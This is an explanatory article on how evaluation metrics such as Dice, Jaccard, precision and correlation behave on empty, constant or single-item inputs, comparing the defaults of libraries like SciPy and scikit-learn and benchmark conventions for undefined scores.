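# How similarity and agreement metrics handle empty, constant and single-item inputs in AI evaluation

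## How a similarity or agreement score becomes undefined

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its output with a reference, a correct answer that people have prepared, and scoring the match. The score may measure how much two sets overlap or how closely two lists of ratings rise and fall together. In a benchmark, researchers average these scores over hundreds or thousands of test cases and rank systems by the average.

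Nearly all of these measures are fractions, and a fraction is undefined when its numerator and denominator are both zero. This can happen with ordinary test data, for example when a scan shows no tumour and the system correctly marks none, or when a language model acting as a judge gives every answer 4 out of 5. An input is degenerate if the measure's formula gives no value for it or can give only one. When a score is undefined, the software still has to return something, and the value it returns unless the user chooses another is its default.

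### Measures of overlap

Suppose, for example, that a system must list the medicines in a patient's record. The reference list contains aspirin, insulin and warfarin, and the system returns aspirin, insulin, codeine and ibuprofen. Two of its answers are right (true positives, TP = 2), two are wrong (false positives, FP = 2), and it missed one medicine (false negatives, FN = 1).

Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, TP / (TP + FP) = 2/4 = 0.5. Recall is the share of the reference that the system found, TP / (TP + FN) = 2/3, or about 0.67. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across the two sets, TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 2/5 = 0.4. The Dice score divides twice the number of shared items by the sum of the two set sizes, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4/7, or about 0.57. Dice is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known in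 classification as F1. Jaccard follows from Dice by the formula J = D / (2 − D), so both are undefined on the same inputs.

None of these four measures counts true negatives, the items that the system correctly left out. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, illustrate this with a constructed example. They hold true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each, and F1 stays at 0.900 as the number of true negatives rises from 0 to 10,000. When the reference and the output are both empty, every item is a true negative, so the Dice score is 0/0 even if the system correctly left out 10,000 items.

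Whether a score is undefined can also depend on how its formula is written. Suppose the reference holds three medicines and the system returns none. Precision is 0/0, so F1 is undefined when computed as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it is 0/3 = 0 when computed from counts. The same happens when the reference is empty and the output is not, because recall is then 0/0. It also happens when both sets hold items but share none, because precision and recall are then both 0, which makes their harmonic mean 0/0. The two versions agree whenever the system has at least one true positive.

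### Measures that compare lists of numbers

Now let a judge model score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, while human raters give the same answers 1, 3, 2 and 10. Pearson correlation measures how far the two lists depart from their own averages together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists, and r = 13 / √(5 · 50), about 0.82. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, which keeps the outlying 10 from distorting the result, and gives 0.8. Kendall correlation compares the order of the answers in each pair. The judge and the raters put five of the six pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67.

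Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting each list's mean. Here it is Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²) = 53/58.5, or about 0.91. The mean, a list's sum divided by its length, is 2.5 for the judge and 4 for the raters. This section includes the mean because accuracy and success rates are means of ones and zeros.

### Which inputs break which measure

Most undefined scores come from an empty input, a constant list or a single item. These cases can overlap. For example, a set is equivalent to a list of yes/no labels, one for each candidate item, so an empty set is a constant list of "no" labels.

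| Measure | Empty input | Constant list | Single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, Dice (F1) | 0/0 if both sets are empty; 0 if only one is | 0/0 if both lists are all "no"; otherwise defined | 0/0 if both labels are "no"; otherwise 0 or 1 |
| Precision | 0/0 if the output is empty | 0/0 if the output is all "no" | 0/0 if the output is "no"; otherwise 0 or 1 |
| Recall | 0/0 if the reference is empty | 0/0 if the reference is all "no" | 0/0 if the reference is "no"; otherwise 0 or 1 |
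| Pearson, Spearman | 0/0 | 0/0 if either list is constant | 0/0 |
| Kendall (adjusted for ties) | 0/0 | 0/0 if either list is constant | 0/0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0/0 | defined, unless a list is all zeros | +1 or −1, unless an item is 0 |
| Mean | 0/0 | the constant itself | the item itself |

Whether Kendall's tau is defined for a constant list depends on the variant. Two items are tied if they have the same score, so every pair in a constant list is tied. One variant divides by the number of all pairs, so a constant list of four items gives 0/6 = 0. The variant that adjusts for ties removes them from the denominator, which gives 0/0 and leaves the score undefined.

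The mean of a single item is defined, but its standard error, the usual estimate of how far a mean may be off, is 0/0. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between raters for chance, is undefined when both raters give every item the same label. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the activations of neural networks, is undefined when one network's activations do not vary across inputs.

A system can still be evaluated when one of its scores is undefined. In a regression example from Baygin and colleagues, a predictor answers 50 to every question. Its Pearson correlation with the true values is undefined, but its average error is defined, at 5.238, and can be compared with that of other predictors.

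### Why the mathematics does not force an answer

A fraction can also be undefined because only its denominator is zero, and this failure is easier to interpret. Baygin and colleagues compute the average percentage error for ten targets, each missed by exactly 1, where one target is 0. The Python library scikit-learn replaces the zero denominator with a tiny number and returns an error of 4.5 × 10¹⁴. Without the zero target, the error is 0.432. The larger number is useless in an average, but it is right that the error is large, because the percentage error from a miss of 1 grows without bound as the target approaches zero.

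The Dice score of two empty sets is 0/0. An undefined point in a function is usually given the value that the function approaches nearby, but Dice approaches no single value as two sets shrink to nothing. If two discs of area a in an image coincide exactly, their overlap is also a, so Dice is 2a / (a + a) = 1 at every size, which suggests that two empty sets should score 1. If the discs do not touch, Dice is 0 / (a + a) = 0 at every size, which suggests 0 just as strongly.

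The score can also approach values between 0 and 1. If the overlap stays at 30% of the area the discs cover together, the score stays at 0.3 as they shrink. The score therefore has no limit as both sets become empty, and no value assigned there would make it continuous. Setting it to 1 or 0 is a decision about what the score is for.

Pearson correlation also becomes undefined abruptly. If the judge's scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are shrunk proportionally towards their average, to 2.4985, 2.4995, 2.5005 and 2.5015, their correlation with the human ratings is still 0.82, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. It stays at 0.82 until the four scores are equal, when it becomes 0/0. In practice, rounding error makes the computed value unreliable slightly before that point. The scientific computing library SciPy warns of possible inaccuracy when a list's spread falls below about one part in ten trillion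 of its average.

### Scores that are defined and carry no information

A metric can return a number without measuring anything. With two data points, Pearson's correlation is always +1 or −1 if the two x values differ and the two y values differ. Let d be the difference between the x values and e the difference between the y values. Each value lies half a difference from its average, so the top of Pearson's formula is de/2 and the bottom is √(d²/2 · e²/2) = |de|/2. If raters gave two answers 2 and 9, a judge who scored them 6 and 7 would correlate perfectly with the raters, as would a judge who scored them 1 and 10.

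If a benchmark computes a correlation for every prompt and each prompt has two answers, the average correlation is the share of prompts ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly. This is a reasonable statistic, but calling it a correlation is misleading. If a judge gives both answers the same score, the list of scores is constant and the correlation for that prompt is undefined.

Average precision, a common summary of how well a system ranks positive items above negative ones, has a less obvious version of the problem. It adds up the precision at each step down the ranking, weighted by the gain in recall at that step. Baygin and colleagues work through the smallest case, one positive and one negative item. If the positive comes first, precision is 1 when recall reaches 1, so the score is 1. If the positive comes second, precision is 1/2 at that point, so the score is 0.5. A random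 ranking therefore scores 0.75 on average, although the textbook baseline is the share of positives, here 0.5. The gap shrinks as the number of items grows, and Baygin and colleagues put the random score at 0.512 for 100 positives and 100 negatives. Neither case produces a warning, because neither involves division by zero.

### NaN and how it spreads

Computer arithmetic has a special value for 0/0, called NaN ("not a number"). Any sum or ordinary mean that includes NaN is also NaN, so one undefined score among a thousand makes the benchmark average NaN.

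Suppose four test cases score 0.9, 0.7, NaN and 0.5. The ordinary mean is NaN. Many libraries offer a second function that skips NaN, and it returns 0.7. This exclusion lowers coverage, the share of test cases included in the average, to three quarters. Replacing NaN with 0 gives a mean of 0.525, and replacing it with 1 gives 0.775. If every case is undefined, even the function that skips NaN has no scores to average.

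Any greater-than, less-than or equality comparison with NaN is false, even when NaN is compared with itself. A release check that blocks a model when its score is below 0.8 will therefore let a NaN score through without warning.

Libraries differ on when they return NaN. If a list is constant, SciPy returns NaN for Pearson correlation and issues a warning. The Matthews correlation coefficient is Pearson correlation for yes/no labels, but scikit-learn returns 0 for it when a list is constant. The user who reported this in scikit-learn's *Add zero_division for single class prediction in MCC* (2024) had expected 1.

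A scorer can also exclude items without producing a NaN. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited the official scorer of ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents. If a system's file had no entry for a question, the scorer dropped that question from the denominator, but it counted wrong answers against the system, so a system could raise its score by skipping hard questions. The scorer also divided by zero when a category of questions was empty. Their revised version gives a missing prediction 0 and marks the score of an empty category as undefined. This distinction is worth keeping because a missing prediction means the system failed to answer a question, while an empty category has no questions to answer.

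### Precision with no positive predictions, and four responses

Conventions differ most visibly on the precision of a system that predicts no positives. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for a positive prediction changes. When a threshold produces no positive predictions, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls precision undefined and moves on to the next threshold. In scikit-learn, *precision_recall_fscore_support* returns 0 with a warning unless the user asks for 1 or NaN, but *precision_recall_curve* ends its output with a point at recall 0 and precision 1 so that the graph starts on the vertical axis.

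David R (2020), in *precision_recall_curve giving incorrect results on very small example*, describes a case of undefined precision with two items, a negative scored 0.25 and a positive scored 0.75. Working by hand, David R discarded the threshold that labels both items negative, because its precision is 0/0. The library's curve still included a point with precision 1 and recall 0. In R, the yardstick package from tidymodels (2025) leaves a class with no predictions out of the average and warns the user, stating how many true cases of that class the data contains.

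That count matters because precision is 0/0 both when a system correctly predicts no positives and when it misses every positive. The always-negative rule that Baygin and colleagues test on 10,000 cases misses all 100 positives, so its precision is undefined. A default of 1 would give that rule perfect precision, and excluding the undefined score would leave its failure out of the average.

It is harder to say how much the choice changes published numbers. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on one classifier of immune cells and got six different areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. They list a fixed starting point at precision 1 as one of five flaws. How a tool joins the curve's points, especially when many items tie, probably explains more of the spread.

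Evaluators respond to an undefined score in four ways, for precision and many other metrics. The first is to award the best value. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025), which proposes a measure for labels with fuzzy boundaries, defines its set-matching score as 1 when both sets are empty and 0 when only one is. The second is to give zero or the worst value on the scale. Scikit-learn's *f1_score* returns zero by default when labels and predictions are all negative.

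*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026), a benchmark of methods that outline structures in medical images, sets Dice to NaN when a class is absent from both the reference and the output, and excludes that class from the mean. The benchmark also measures the distance between the two outlines, but instead of excluding a pair of empty images from this metric, it gives them a distance of 0, the best possible score.

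In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, one class appears in neither the labels nor the predictions, so its F1 is undefined. For the same predictions, the average F1 is 0.667 if the evaluator leaves that class out and 0.444 if the evaluator counts its F1 as 0. Counting it as 1 would give 0.778.

The remaining option is to use a different measure for the cases where the first is undefined. *AgroVG* (2026), a benchmark in which models locate objects in agricultural images, includes queries whose target is not in the picture. For these queries, it reports how often the model marked nothing instead of measuring overlap. The results still depend on a convention, because the evaluator treats a missing or unreadable mask as an empty one. The model gets no credit for such a mask when the target is present, but is counted as correct when the target is absent.

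## The view that two empty inputs agree perfectly

Suppose a patient takes no medicines and the system lists none. The reference and the output are the same set, and overlap scores give 1 to any two identical non-empty sets, so it seems natural to give 1 to this pair too. People who do so also have a practical reason, since an empty output is sometimes the correct answer and a correct answer should get full marks.

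### Identity and the triangle inequality

The argument from identity is clearest in terms of distance. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index. A distance is a metric if it is never negative, is the same in both directions, is 0 exactly when the two objects are identical, and satisfies the triangle inequality. This inequality requires the distance from A to B to be at most the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, point out that search and clustering programs rely on it to save work. If A is 0.1 from C and B is 0.9 from C, then A and B are at least 0.8 apart, so a program looking for close pairs can skip this pair.

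The empty set is identical to itself, so the Jaccard distance can be a metric only if two empty sets are at distance 0, which makes their Jaccard index 1. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives two short proofs of the triangle inequality, and SciPy cites the note for the both-empty value. But Kosub assumes that value rather than deriving it, since the opening formula defines the index of two empty sets as 1. In a more general version, where a function measures the size of a set, Kosub sets the distance to 0 whenever the two sets together have size 0. In the first proof, Kosub notes that the inequality holds if any of the three sets has size 0, then proves only the remaining cases.

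The triangle inequality would also hold for empty sets under other conventions. Let c be the distance between two empty sets, somewhere from 0 to 1. An empty set is at distance 1 from any non-empty set. If only C is empty, the inequality requires the distance from A to B to be at most 2. If A and B are empty and C is not, it requires c to be at most 2, and if all three are empty, it requires c to be at most 2c. These conditions always hold, as do those in the remaining cases. Scoring two empty sets as 0, which makes c equal to 1, therefore violates only the requirement that identical objects be at distance 0, so the mathematical case for a score of 1 depends entirely on that requirement.

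One objection to scoring two empty sets as 1 is that they are also disjoint. Bădică and Bădică describe the Jaccard index as 0 for disjoint sets and 1 for identical ones, and two empty sets are the only pair that fits both descriptions. The case for 1 is stronger, and I think most mathematicians would agree, because a metric must put identical objects at distance 0 but need not put disjoint objects at distance 1.

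Even so, recent work still sets the value by definition. The main theorem of Bădică and Bădică covers more general structures than sets, but it assumes that every element has a size above zero. This excludes ordinary counting, where the empty set has size 0. In another theorem, they allow size 0 and define the distance between two empty elements as 0 to avoid dividing by zero.

The argument is weaker for other measures. The Dice distance, 1 minus the Dice score, is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. The sets {aspirin} and {insulin} are at distance 1, but each is only 1/3 from {aspirin, insulin}, and those two distances add up to only 2/3. Supporters of a Dice score of 1 for two empty sets can still argue that any set should agree perfectly with itself. That argument fails for Pearson correlation. A list correlates at +1 with itself and at −1 with its own negative. Subtracting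 the mean from a constant list leaves all zeros, and a list of zeros is its own negative, so the same reasoning would give both +1 and −1.

### SciPy's change from NaN to 0

Until version 1.2.0, SciPy's *jaccard* function returned NaN for two all-zero vectors. The release notes for that version record the change to a distance of 0, and the current documentation includes an example that compares three zeros with three zeros. The new value is more useful for a search program because comparisons with NaN are false, so under the old rule an empty record would never have counted as close to an exact copy of itself.

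Other libraries also treat two empty inputs as identical when computing distances. scikit-learn's *Version 0.20* changelog lists this as a bug fix to the Jaccard distance used in neighbour searches, although the library's Jaccard score for evaluation has the opposite default. The *skfp.distances.dice_binary_distance* function in scikit-fingerprints, a library for comparing molecules, returns 0 for two all-zero vectors.

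These functions treat both vectors alike, but in an evaluation one is the reference and the other is a system's output. An empty output may come from a careful search or from a program that crashed, and it is identical to an empty reference in both cases.

### The MeshMetrics rule

The most explicit version of the rule comes from medical imaging, where a mask marks the pixels that belong to a tumour or an organ. *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) presents a Python package for comparing masks. Their earlier audit found that 11 tools handled empty masks inconsistently. The package gives the best possible value when both masks are empty, on the grounds that the two align perfectly, and the worst possible value when only one is. It also issues a warning and sets a flag that identifies the empty mask.

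They compared this with two established tools. In the table, the Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the two outlines, or a high percentile of the gaps. The mean surface distance is the average gap.

| Measure | Empty masks | Google DeepMind | Metrics Reloaded | MeshMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dice | both | NaN | 1 | 1 |
| Hausdorff distance | one | infinite | NaN | infinite |
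| Hausdorff distance | both | infinite | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| Mean surface distance | one | NaN | NaN | infinite |
| Mean surface distance | both | NaN | 0 mm | 0 mm |

Google DeepMind's tool gives two empty masks an infinite Hausdorff distance, the worst possible score. Metrics Reloaded gives a correctly empty mask a perfect 0 mm but returns NaN when the system misses a tumour altogether. If an analyst skips NaN values when averaging, that miss does not affect the system's average. A perfect score for two empty masks therefore makes sense only if there is also a penalty when just one is empty. An infinite distance is a difficult penalty to use because a single one makes the average infinite.

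Podobnik and Vrtovec themselves warn that many empty inputs can push an average close to its maximum, particularly in studies of disease, where most images may contain nothing to mark. Let p be the share of scans with an empty reference, s the share of those that the system correctly leaves blank, and M its mean Dice on the other scans. The overall mean is ps + (1 − p)M. Suppose 90 of 100 scans show no tumour, and two systems leave all 90 blank. If one has a mean Dice of 0.5 on the other ten scans and the second has 0.8, their overall means are 0.95 and 0.98, so a gap of 0.3 on the tumours shrinks to 0.03. If the better system also marks one stray pixel on five of the 90 tumour-free scans, its mean falls to 0.93 and it ranks below the worse one.

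### When an empty answer is the right one

The practical argument is strongest in question answering, where a system that always answers will sometimes invent an answer. SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, originally contained only questions that the paragraph answered. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer, each written so that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. On these questions, abstaining scored 1 and any other response scored 0 under both exact match and F1, which here measures word overlap.

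This convention rewards a system for abstaining on unanswerable questions. Suppose a system estimates that a question is unanswerable with probability q, and that its answer would have an expected F1 of m if the question is answerable. Its expected score is (1 − q)m if it answers and q if it abstains, so abstaining is better once q exceeds m/(1 + m), or about 0.44 if m is 0.8. If two empty answers scored 0, abstaining would always score 0 and guessing could never do worse. Rajpurkar and colleagues tuned the systems they tested to the scoring rule by choosing each system's threshold for abstaining to maximise its F1 on a development set.

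Later benchmarks keep the credit but differ on what counts as an empty answer. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long medical dialogues, computes F1 only on answerable questions. Its combined score uses a judge model's verdicts on answerable questions and the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones. The scorer counts phrases such as "cannot be determined" as abstentions, since language models rarely abstain by returning an empty string. The revised ConditionalQA scorer by Xiao and Cai gives a missing prediction 0, so a crash is not mistaken for a judgement that the question is unanswerable. It can still give full marks to an explicitly empty list of answers on an unanswerable question. Three models returned valid empty lists for 9, 17 and 16 of the 285 questions.

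Information extraction raises the same issue, because many documents lack some of the details to be extracted. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compares the information that people and a language model extracted from research papers. If both left a field empty, it scores 1.0 because they agree that the information is absent.

The both-empty rule in *Semantic F1 Scores* matters most for one of its datasets, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for moral themes, in which most comments have no label. The rule affects the version that scores each comment and then averages. It does not affect the pooled version, which adds up true positives, false positives and false negatives across all comments, because a both-empty comment adds nothing to these totals. Researchers can therefore report very different numbers from the same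 predictions under the same rule, depending on which version they use. *Semantic F1 Scores* also states that its averaged score equals ordinary F1 when there is no partial credit for related labels. For both-empty comments, this is true only if ordinary F1 also counts them as 1, which is not scikit-learn's default.

### Smoothing terms

A program can adopt the rule without anyone deciding to. Many implementations add a small constant, a smoothing term, so that the fraction never becomes 0/0. Let I be the number of shared pixels, A and B the sizes of the two masks, and e the constant. With e in both the numerator and the denominator, the Dice score becomes

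(2I + e) / (A + B + e)

and two empty masks score e/e = 1. With e in the denominator alone, the score is 2I / (A + B + e), and two empty masks score 0/e = 0. The size of e makes no difference to either result. A programmer who adds the term to prevent a crash has also chosen between full marks and none.

For Jaccard, the version that adds e to both the numerator and the denominator fits Kosub's general formula. If the size of a set is its number of items plus e, the empty set has size e, and the index of two empty sets works out to e/e = 1. Kosub's proof applies, so the smoothed distance still satisfies the triangle inequality. This replaces a choice about the score of two empty sets with a choice about the size of the empty set.

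The size of e does matter for masks that are nearly empty. If the reference is empty and the system marks V pixels, the smoothed Dice score is e/(V + e). When e is 10⁻⁷, one stray pixel lowers the score from 1 to almost 0. When e is 1, one stray pixel lowers it only to 0.5, and two single-pixel masks that don't overlap score 1/3.

In *The Dice loss in the context of missing or empty labels*, Tilborghs, Bertels and colleagues (2022) studied the smoothing term e in training, where a network learns by reducing 1 minus a smoothed Dice score. They found that most papers leave the term out of their formula and do not give its value. In the team's experience, it is usually around 10⁻⁷. When the reference is empty, the training signal for removing a false mark has size e/(V + e)², where V is the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) the network marks. With 8,789 marked voxels and a term of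 10⁻⁷, the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵, too weak for the network to learn from.

Tilborghs and colleagues suggest setting e to the average size of the structure instead, which was 8,789 voxels in one of their brain-tumour experiments. This raises the signal to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and they report that the network then handles empty references correctly. The same value would be a poor choice for evaluation, because a false tumour of 8,789 voxels on a clean scan would score 0.5.

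### The system that never outputs anything

The main objection to the rule is that a system that always returns nothing gets full marks on every empty case, so its average score is the share of cases with an empty reference. In SQuAD 2.0, 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, so always abstaining scores 48.9. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3, which is closer to the 48.9 from always abstaining than to the human score of 89.5. Some of the credit for abstaining is also undeserved, because 7 of the 100 supposedly unanswerable development questions that the researchers checked had answers.

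Publishing the silent system's score, as they did, is a partial defence. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents must label large datasets on a limited budget, builds that score into its metric. Its evaluators replace missing predictions with uninformative fallback answers, such as empty strings in one task. An agent's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between an all-fallback system and a perfect one, so a silent system scores 0. On SQuAD 2.0 the same formula would give the best system (66.3 − 48.9) / (100 − 48.9), or 0.34, and people 0.79. Within a single task, though, this rescaling cannot change the order of systems, so it would not correct the reversed ranking in the tumour example.

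A better defense of the rule is to report empty cases separately, which the MeshMetrics flags make possible. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) reports an overall F1, an F1 for cases that should be empty, and an F1 for cases that should not. A system that always returns nothing would get a perfect score on the empty cases and 0 on the others, so its failure would be obvious.

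*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether language models decline questions they cannot answer, likewise reports accuracy beside abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. s1.1 32B and a Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same accuracy (0.80 and 0.79) but abstention recall of 0.43 and 0.67. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the benchmark also reports abstention precision, which *TIAR* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, describes as the share of abstentions that were warranted. This precision is 0/0 for a model that never abstains.

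Separate scores still don't show whether a system looked before it reported finding nothing. *GroundEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with company records, includes questions about whether something did not happen. In one case, an agent answered that nobody had created a particular page. Two judge models scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 because it sounded plausible, although the records the agent was supposed to search included a page that directly answered the question. For such questions, the benchmark also reports how much of the relevant material the agent searched.

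## The view that an undefined score should count as zero or the worst value

Some evaluators treat a score as credit for demonstrated skill, because an empty answer does not show whether a system searched. A system that outlines a tumour has shown that it can find one, but a program that always returns blank images would also leave a healthy scan blank, so on this view a blank result has not yet earned credit.

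The case is strongest when an output is missing altogether. The program trec_eval scores search engines at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations. Its version 8.1 documentation, published by the US standards institute NIST, warns that the program by default skips any query for which an engine retrieved no documents, even if relevant ones exist, so a wrongly empty result goes unnoticed. An option counts such queries as 0, which the documentation describes as reasonable for TREC's standard measures but perhaps not for others.

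A similar argument applies when the correct output is nothing. In 2015, TREC tested systems that send relevant tweets to a user's phone, and on some days a topic had no relevant tweets. On those days the official metric gave a system 1 for sending nothing and 0 for sending anything. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems*, compared this with a variant that gives every system 0 on those days. In favour of the variant, they argue that users see only the tweets they receive, so they cannot tell whether there was anything relevant to send and have no reason to reward silence. The official rule also makes systems hard to tune, because sending a single tweet on a day with no relevant ones drops the score from 1 to 0.

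A run that never sent anything scored 0.2471 under the official metric, higher than most competing systems. Under the variant, it got no credit, and systems that sent more relevant tweets tended to score higher. Tan and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the two sets of scores, so the choice of convention strongly affected which systems scored well. They consider both rules defensible, since a user who follows many topics does not want constant useless notifications. Without studies of real users, they could not say which metric better matches users' preferences.

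### The zero_division setting

Scikit-learn's functions for precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard share a setting called *zero_division*, which determines the value they return when a score is undefined. The default is 0 with a warning, and the user can change it to 1. For precision, recall and F1, version 1.3 added a NaN option that excludes undefined scores from the average. The documentation for *jaccard_score* lists only 0 and 1, so a user who wants to exclude undefined Jaccard scores must identify them separately.

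The *zero_division* setting affects only the measure that is undefined. If it is set to 1 and the model outputs an empty list for a patient who takes three medicines, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.

Two all-zero vectors have a Jaccard similarity of 1 in SciPy and 0 in scikit-learn. SciPy's *jaccard* and scikit-learn's *jaccard_score* both return 0 for them, but SciPy's function returns a distance rather than a similarity.

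Replacing scikit-learn's Jaccard function with SciPy's can change a benchmark score even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose 90 of 100 scans are healthy, a system leaves all 90 blank, and its mean Jaccard index on the other ten is 0.5. Its overall mean is 0.05 with scikit-learn's default, which counts the undefined scores as 0, and 0.95 with SciPy's convention, which counts them as 1. Only the scikit-learn function issues a warning that some scores were undefined.

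### The Dutch Draw argument

Zero is the lowest possible Jaccard index, but low values are good for many other measures, so zero is not always the worst score. This problem came up in work on the Dutch Draw, a baseline for classifiers that choose between two labels. The baseline labels a random subset of the cases positive, using whichever subset size gives the best expected score. A trained classifier that cannot beat it has probably learned nothing useful.

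In *The Dutch Draw* (2022), van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues avoided undefined scores by assumption, for example by requiring at least one positive prediction for precision. In a follow-up, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues wanted to include every subset size, even zero, so they needed a value for the undefined cases. They considered setting every fraction with a zero denominator to 0, but rejected this because a classifier could then do well on a measure that should be minimised by making it undefined.

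The false discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP), shows how this happens. It is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, and a classifier makes 80 correct and 90 wrong positive predictions, so its rate is 90/170, or about 0.53. Random positive predictions would be wrong 90% of the time on average, however many there were. A classifier that predicts no positives has a rate of 0/0. If this counts as 0, that classifier beats the trained one and becomes the baseline, which no classifier with even one false positive can match.

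The convention is also inconsistent. Precision and the false discovery rate add up to 1 whenever they are defined, but setting both to 0 when they are undefined gives the same predictions the worst possible precision and the best possible false discovery rate.

Pries and colleagues instead give every undefined case a constant that depends on the goal:

- If lower values are better, the constant is the largest value the measure can take.
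- If higher values are better, it is the smallest value the measure can take.

A classifier that predicts no positives now has a false discovery rate of 1 and a precision of 0, which add up to 1 as they should. The baseline for the false discovery rate becomes 0.9, and the trained classifier beats it.

Pries and colleagues say that scoring an undefined case as zero or the worst value always puts the classifier that produced it at a disadvantage, but this is true only if the classifier could have avoided the undefined case. When a test set contains no positives, recall is 0/0 for every classifier, so they all receive the same 0. F1 on that test set is 0/0 only for a classifier that correctly predicts no positives, while one that raises false alarms scores 0 anyway. Replacing undefined scores with 0 therefore removes any reward for them, but it also makes these two classifiers indistinguishable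 by F1.

The worst value can also be too harsh. The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, so a classifier that labels everything negative would get −1, the same score as one that is wrong on every case. This is harmless when choosing a baseline, because the Dutch Draw uses another subset size. On a leaderboard, it would rank a classifier that carries no information below one that guesses at random.

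Some measures, such as the distance between the outlines of two masks, have no worst value, so the evaluator has to choose how heavily to penalize a missed structure. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* sets this distance to 1,000 when only one of the two masks is empty. One such case in 100 images adds 10 to the average distance, while a penalty of 500 would add 5.

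### What a zero means on different scales

The table shows what a reader would conclude when a metric returns 0. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values a model's predictions explain. A harm rate is the share of a model's answers that evaluators judge harmful.

| Measure | When it is undefined | Meaning of a returned 0 | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, F1, Jaccard | reference and output both empty | worst score | 0 |
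| Precision | no positive predictions | worst score | 0 |
| Pearson, Spearman, Matthews | a constant list | chance level | −1 |
| R² | constant true values, all predicted exactly | no better than predicting the mean | no lower limit |
| False discovery rate | no positive predictions | best score | 1 |
| False positive rate | no actual negatives | best score | 1 |
| Distance between outlines | an empty mask | best score | no upper limit |
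| Gap in recall between two groups | no positives in one group | no bias | 1 |
| Harm rate | no answers to judge | no harm | 1 |

Returning 0 for an undefined score is cautious only for measures such as Dice and precision, where 0 is the worst score. For an error rate, a distance, a bias gap or a harm rate, 0 is the best possible result, even though there is no evidence for it. A team that sets every undefined value to 0 will therefore be strict about accuracy but will report an undefined harm rate as a perfect safety result.

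Zero is easier to defend for a correlation. If a judge model gives every answer 4 out of 5 and an evaluator breaks the ties at random, the expected rank correlation with human ratings is 0. The constant judge then gets the same score as a judge that guesses, which seems fair because neither helps to order the answers. It also scores higher than a judge that tends to put them in the wrong order.

Counting an undefined score as zero can distort a bias gap in either direction, depending on which groups' scores are undefined. Suppose a model's recall is 0.7 for one group, and the other group contains no positives. If the software returns 0 for the second group's recall, the gap is 0.7, which looks like severe bias against that group. If neither group contains positives, both recalls become 0 and so does the gap, which looks like perfect fairness.

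Undefined scores are more likely in small groups. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted how often 21 metrics are undefined across all possible combinations of true and false positives and negatives. By their formulas, a group of ten people has 286 possible combinations. Recall is undefined in 11 of them (3.8%) and the Matthews coefficient in 40. F1 is undefined in 66 if computed from precision and recall, but in only one if computed from counts. For a group of 100, the share for recall falls below 0.1%. These shares are not probabilities, because the combinations are not equally likely in real data, but they show why a default matters more for a small minority group than for a whole test set.

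Returning 0 can even give a failed query a better score than any successful one. One of trec_eval's minor measures is the rank of the first relevant document. The best possible rank is 1, but the program reports 0 if the engine found no relevant document. If an engine's first relevant document is at rank 3 for one query and it finds none for another, its average rank is 1.5, which is better than its rank on the successful query.

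### The effect on a macro average

A macro average is the unweighted mean of the per-class scores. Suppose a test has ten classes, two of them never occur in the labels or the predictions, and the F1 for each of the other eight is 0.9. Those eight scores add up to 7.2, and the macro average depends on how the two undefined scores are treated. The last column shows what happens if the classifier assigns a single case to one of the absent classes. That class then has a false positive and no true positives, so its F1 is defined and equals 0. The column ignores the small effect on the case's true class.

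| Score for an absent class | Macro F1 | After one stray prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2/10 = 0.72 | 7.2/10 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 9.2/10 = 0.92 | 8.2/10 = 0.82 |
| excluded | 7.2/8 = 0.90 | 7.2/9 = 0.80 |

In scikit-learn, the macro-averaged F1 depends on whether the user lists the classes. By default, the average includes only classes that occur in the labels or the predictions, so the result is 0.90. If the user passes a list of all ten classes, the two absent classes each get an F1 of 0, and the same predictions score 0.72.

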